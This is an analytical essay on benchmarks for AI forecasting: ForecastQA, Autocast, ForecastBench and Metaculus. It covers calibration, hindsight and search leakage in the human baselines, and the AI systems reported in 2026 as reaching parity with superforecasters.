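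Statisticians call scores with this property proper. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such scores reward both calibration and sharpness, meaning probabilities that are far from the middle when the evidence justifies it. On a set with equal numbers of each answer, a model that always gives a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help distinguish one answer from the other. Because a Brier score combines both qualities in one number, ForecastQA would have needed a separate calibration analysis, for which Jin and colleagues already had the model probabilities.

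Zou and colleagues were not much stricter with Autocast, since their main results table gives accuracy for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions and the calibration results are in the appendix. They measured calibration by sorting forecasts into groups of 50 with similar probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often the answers were right. The error was 40% for their largest model that read ten articles at once, 17% for a model that read one article a day and learned partly from the crowd forecast, and 8% for the crowd itself.

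The model with the 40% error was slightly more accurate, answering 65.4% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 62.9% for the other model. Anyone who chose between the two from the main table would probably have picked the one with far less reliable probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, FOReCAst, centres on confidence, but for yes-no questions it compares the model's confidence with a figure derived from the crowd's last forecast on Metaculus rather than with the outcome. The formula converts a crowd probability of 50% for the correct answer into a confidence of 0.50, and a probability of 100% into only 0.73. A model that is certain and correct therefore scores worse than one that reports 73%. ForecastQA's Brier score, which compares probabilities with outcomes, is easier to interpret.

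### Seven graduate students

Jin and colleagues got their human scores from seven computer science graduate students who had not helped write the questions. The students answered 150 questions drawn at random from the test set. In one condition they read the ten articles retrieved for the models, and in the other they could search Google for anything published before the question's timestamp. The researchers used the majority answer to each question.

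Jin and colleagues asked the students not to use what they knew about the outcomes and to skip a question if they couldn't avoid using that knowledge. On average, the students skipped 28.3% of the questions.

Zou and colleagues call this baseline unrealistic because the students answered in retrospect. The instruction to skip helps only when a student recognises that they know the outcome. Someone who half-remembers a headline may find one answer more plausible and mistake this for judgment. For the question about the attack on Saudi oil sites, a student would have to work out what they would have guessed in August 2019, before they heard of the attack.

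Skipping also means that the students were scored only on the questions they felt able to answer fairly, while the models had to answer all 1,092. The skipped questions were presumably about events big enough to remember, and it is hard to say whether they were easier or harder to predict than the rest.

Hindsight probably raised the students' score, but inexperience and limited subject knowledge may have lowered it. Jin and colleagues don't mention the students having any forecasting experience, and a computer scientist has no special reason to know about European vaccination law. So 79.4% is a poor guide to how well skilled forecasters could have done in 2019.

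### Nineteen points or eleven

The 19-point gap in the abstract is between students who could search Google and a model that had ten articles. In their results, Jin and colleagues also report the fairer comparison, in which people and models have the same articles and models trail by more than ten points.

| Questions | Students with Google | Students with the same articles | Most accurate model |
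|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | 81.3% | 74.6% | 70.3% |
| Four-choice | 77.4% | 64.9% | 48.4% |
| All | 79.4% | 71.2% | 60.1% |

When the students and the model use the same articles, the gap falls to 11 points overall and is only four on yes-no questions, so the students' advantage was mostly on four-choice questions. Their overall score of 71.2% also seems to include too many yes-no questions. It implies that these made up nearly two-thirds of the questions they answered, compared with 53% of the test set. With the test set's mix, the students would have scored about 70%, ten points ahead of the model.

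With only 150 questions, chance matters too. The standard error of the students' 71.2% score is √(0.712 × 0.288 / 150), or 3.7 percentage points, and that of the model's score on 1,092 questions is 1.5 points. The 11-point gap therefore has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. If skipping left only about 108 questions, the range would be 2 to 20. The four-point gap on yes-no questions has a margin of roughly ten points, so it doesn't show that the students were better on those.

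These margins account only for chance in the selection of questions. Seven other students might have done better or worse, and no margin of error accounts for hindsight. Scoring the model on the same questions as the students would have given a more precise comparison.

### Searching for old news

The students' Google score has another problem, because date-limited searches can return information from after the cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured how often this happens for 393 resolved Metaculus questions. The study used Google's date filter to exclude pages dated after each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

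For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major leakage, meaning later information that strongly suggested the outcome or settled part of it. For 41%, a page gave the answer outright. The grading matched human judgments on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, but it was fairly reliable at identifying pages that gave the answer.

One question, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-tracking database first published in 2017, which its owners updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in the main text, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

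The researchers then tested how much such pages help a model, using 93 yes-no questions for which the search had found a page revealing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. With clean pages, it did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. The same answer would score 0.5 on ForecastQA's scale, because these scores count only the probability of "yes", while ForecastQA's also count the probability of "no".

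The students could easily have come across similar pages. They scored eight points higher with Google than with the ten articles, and some of that gain may have come from leaks, but the audit doesn't show how much. The students were searching for news from 2019, probably within two years of the events, and pages leak more as they get older: later information appeared on 46% of the pages for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for 2025. A student would also read far fewer than 100 pages, and might skip a question after seeing its answer. The 79.4% score is probably too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

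### Autocast's crowd

Autocast avoids hindsight by using forecasts that people made in tournaments before the outcomes were known. The crowd got 92.4% of the true-or-false questions right, while the best model got 65.4%.

This is a better human baseline than ForecastQA's, but it is also very demanding, because Zou and colleagues used the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. By then, forecasters have often seen most of the relevant news. An election, for example, is much easier to forecast the night before the vote than in the spring. Among questions open for at least two months, the crowd's accuracy rose steadily as the resolution date approached.

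The 92.4% therefore can't serve as a target for ForecastQA, which has different questions and timestamps that may be weeks before the outcome. The comparison is uneven even within Autocast. Like the crowd, the models could use news up to the closing date, but the 65.4% model read only ten shortened articles per question, while the crowd could read anything and combined the judgments of many people.

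Autocast contains the data for a fairer test, because it records the crowd forecast over time. Researchers could take the crowd forecast from 30 days before a question closes and give a model only the news available by that day. Both forecasts would then be made equally far ahead of the outcome, though people could still use more sources.

### Questions that are still open

Real forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, and good ones know how much to change them after a surprising poll or a denied rumour. ForecastQA cannot measure this skill because every question was already resolved when it entered the dataset and because a model answers each one only once.

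*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani et al., 2025) mentions ForecastQA among the static benchmarks of resolved questions it was meant to improve on. Newer models have been trained on text that reports the outcomes, and the paper points out that developers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate their results. Unresolved questions make exaggeration harder because nobody yet has the answers to tune a model to.

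ForecastBench contains only questions about events that have not happened yet. Every two weeks, it releases 1,000 questions, and developers have 24 hours to submit their models' probabilities. About half of the questions combine two simpler ones, such as whether two events will both happen. For the first round, in 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, answered a sample of 200 questions. Their forecasts were due on the same day as the models', so they did not have to ignore outcomes they already knew.

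The main drawback is delay. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although preliminary results take about ten days. Some questions have ten-year horizons, so forecasts from 2024 won't all have final scores until 2034.

ForecastBench also needs a constant supply of questions that a computer can resolve. It takes some from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates the rest from databases using fixed templates. One generated question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. The wording is clear and the database supplies the answer, but such a template could never produce a question about whether schools will admit unvaccinated children. ForecastQA covered a wider range of subjects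 because it drew its questions from random news articles.

ForecastBench doesn't fully solve the problem of updating either. Models can enter each new round, but the benchmark does not test how they revise their forecasts on the same question from day to day.

### Models and experts in late 2026

In the 2024 round, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the public's 0.121. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

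The gap has since closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that three months earlier, superforecasters had led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8. These scores use ForecastBench's newer scale, on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

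Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 forecasts and that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair, because ForecastBench has new questions every fortnight and a human baseline that is two years old.

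Good Judgment also suspects that models may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster reliably scored better than those prices after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both people and models may therefore be able to score well on market questions by doing little more than staying close to the price.

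Metaculus runs a live test with new human forecasts each season, so its human baseline stays current. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead in the summer 2026 season was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won a separate competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time.

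The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people on the kinds of questions used in tournaments. Most of these systems were built specifically for forecasting. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results yet.
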